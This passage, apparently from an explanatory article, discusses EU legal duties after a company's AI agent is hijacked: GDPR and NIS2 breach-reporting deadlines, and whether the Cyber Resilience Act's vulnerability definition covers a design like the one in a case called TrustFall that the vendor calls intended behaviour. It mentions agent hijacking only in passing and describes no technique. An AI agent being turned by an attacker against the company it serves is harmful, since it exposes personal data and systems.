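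The Act places these duties on the company that makes the product, but a company whose own agent was hijacked may have separate duties. If the attacker obtained personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally requires the company to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure must also report significant incidents under the NIS2 directive, starting with an early warning within 24 hours.

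The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, with no exception for weaknesses that the vendor regards as intended behaviour. This makes it harder for a vendor to argue that it has nothing to report because the user accepted a trust dialog. The same argument is stronger in a bug-bounty programme, where the vendor sets the rules. Regulators, and eventually the courts, would have to decide whether a design like the one in TrustFall fits the Act's definition.
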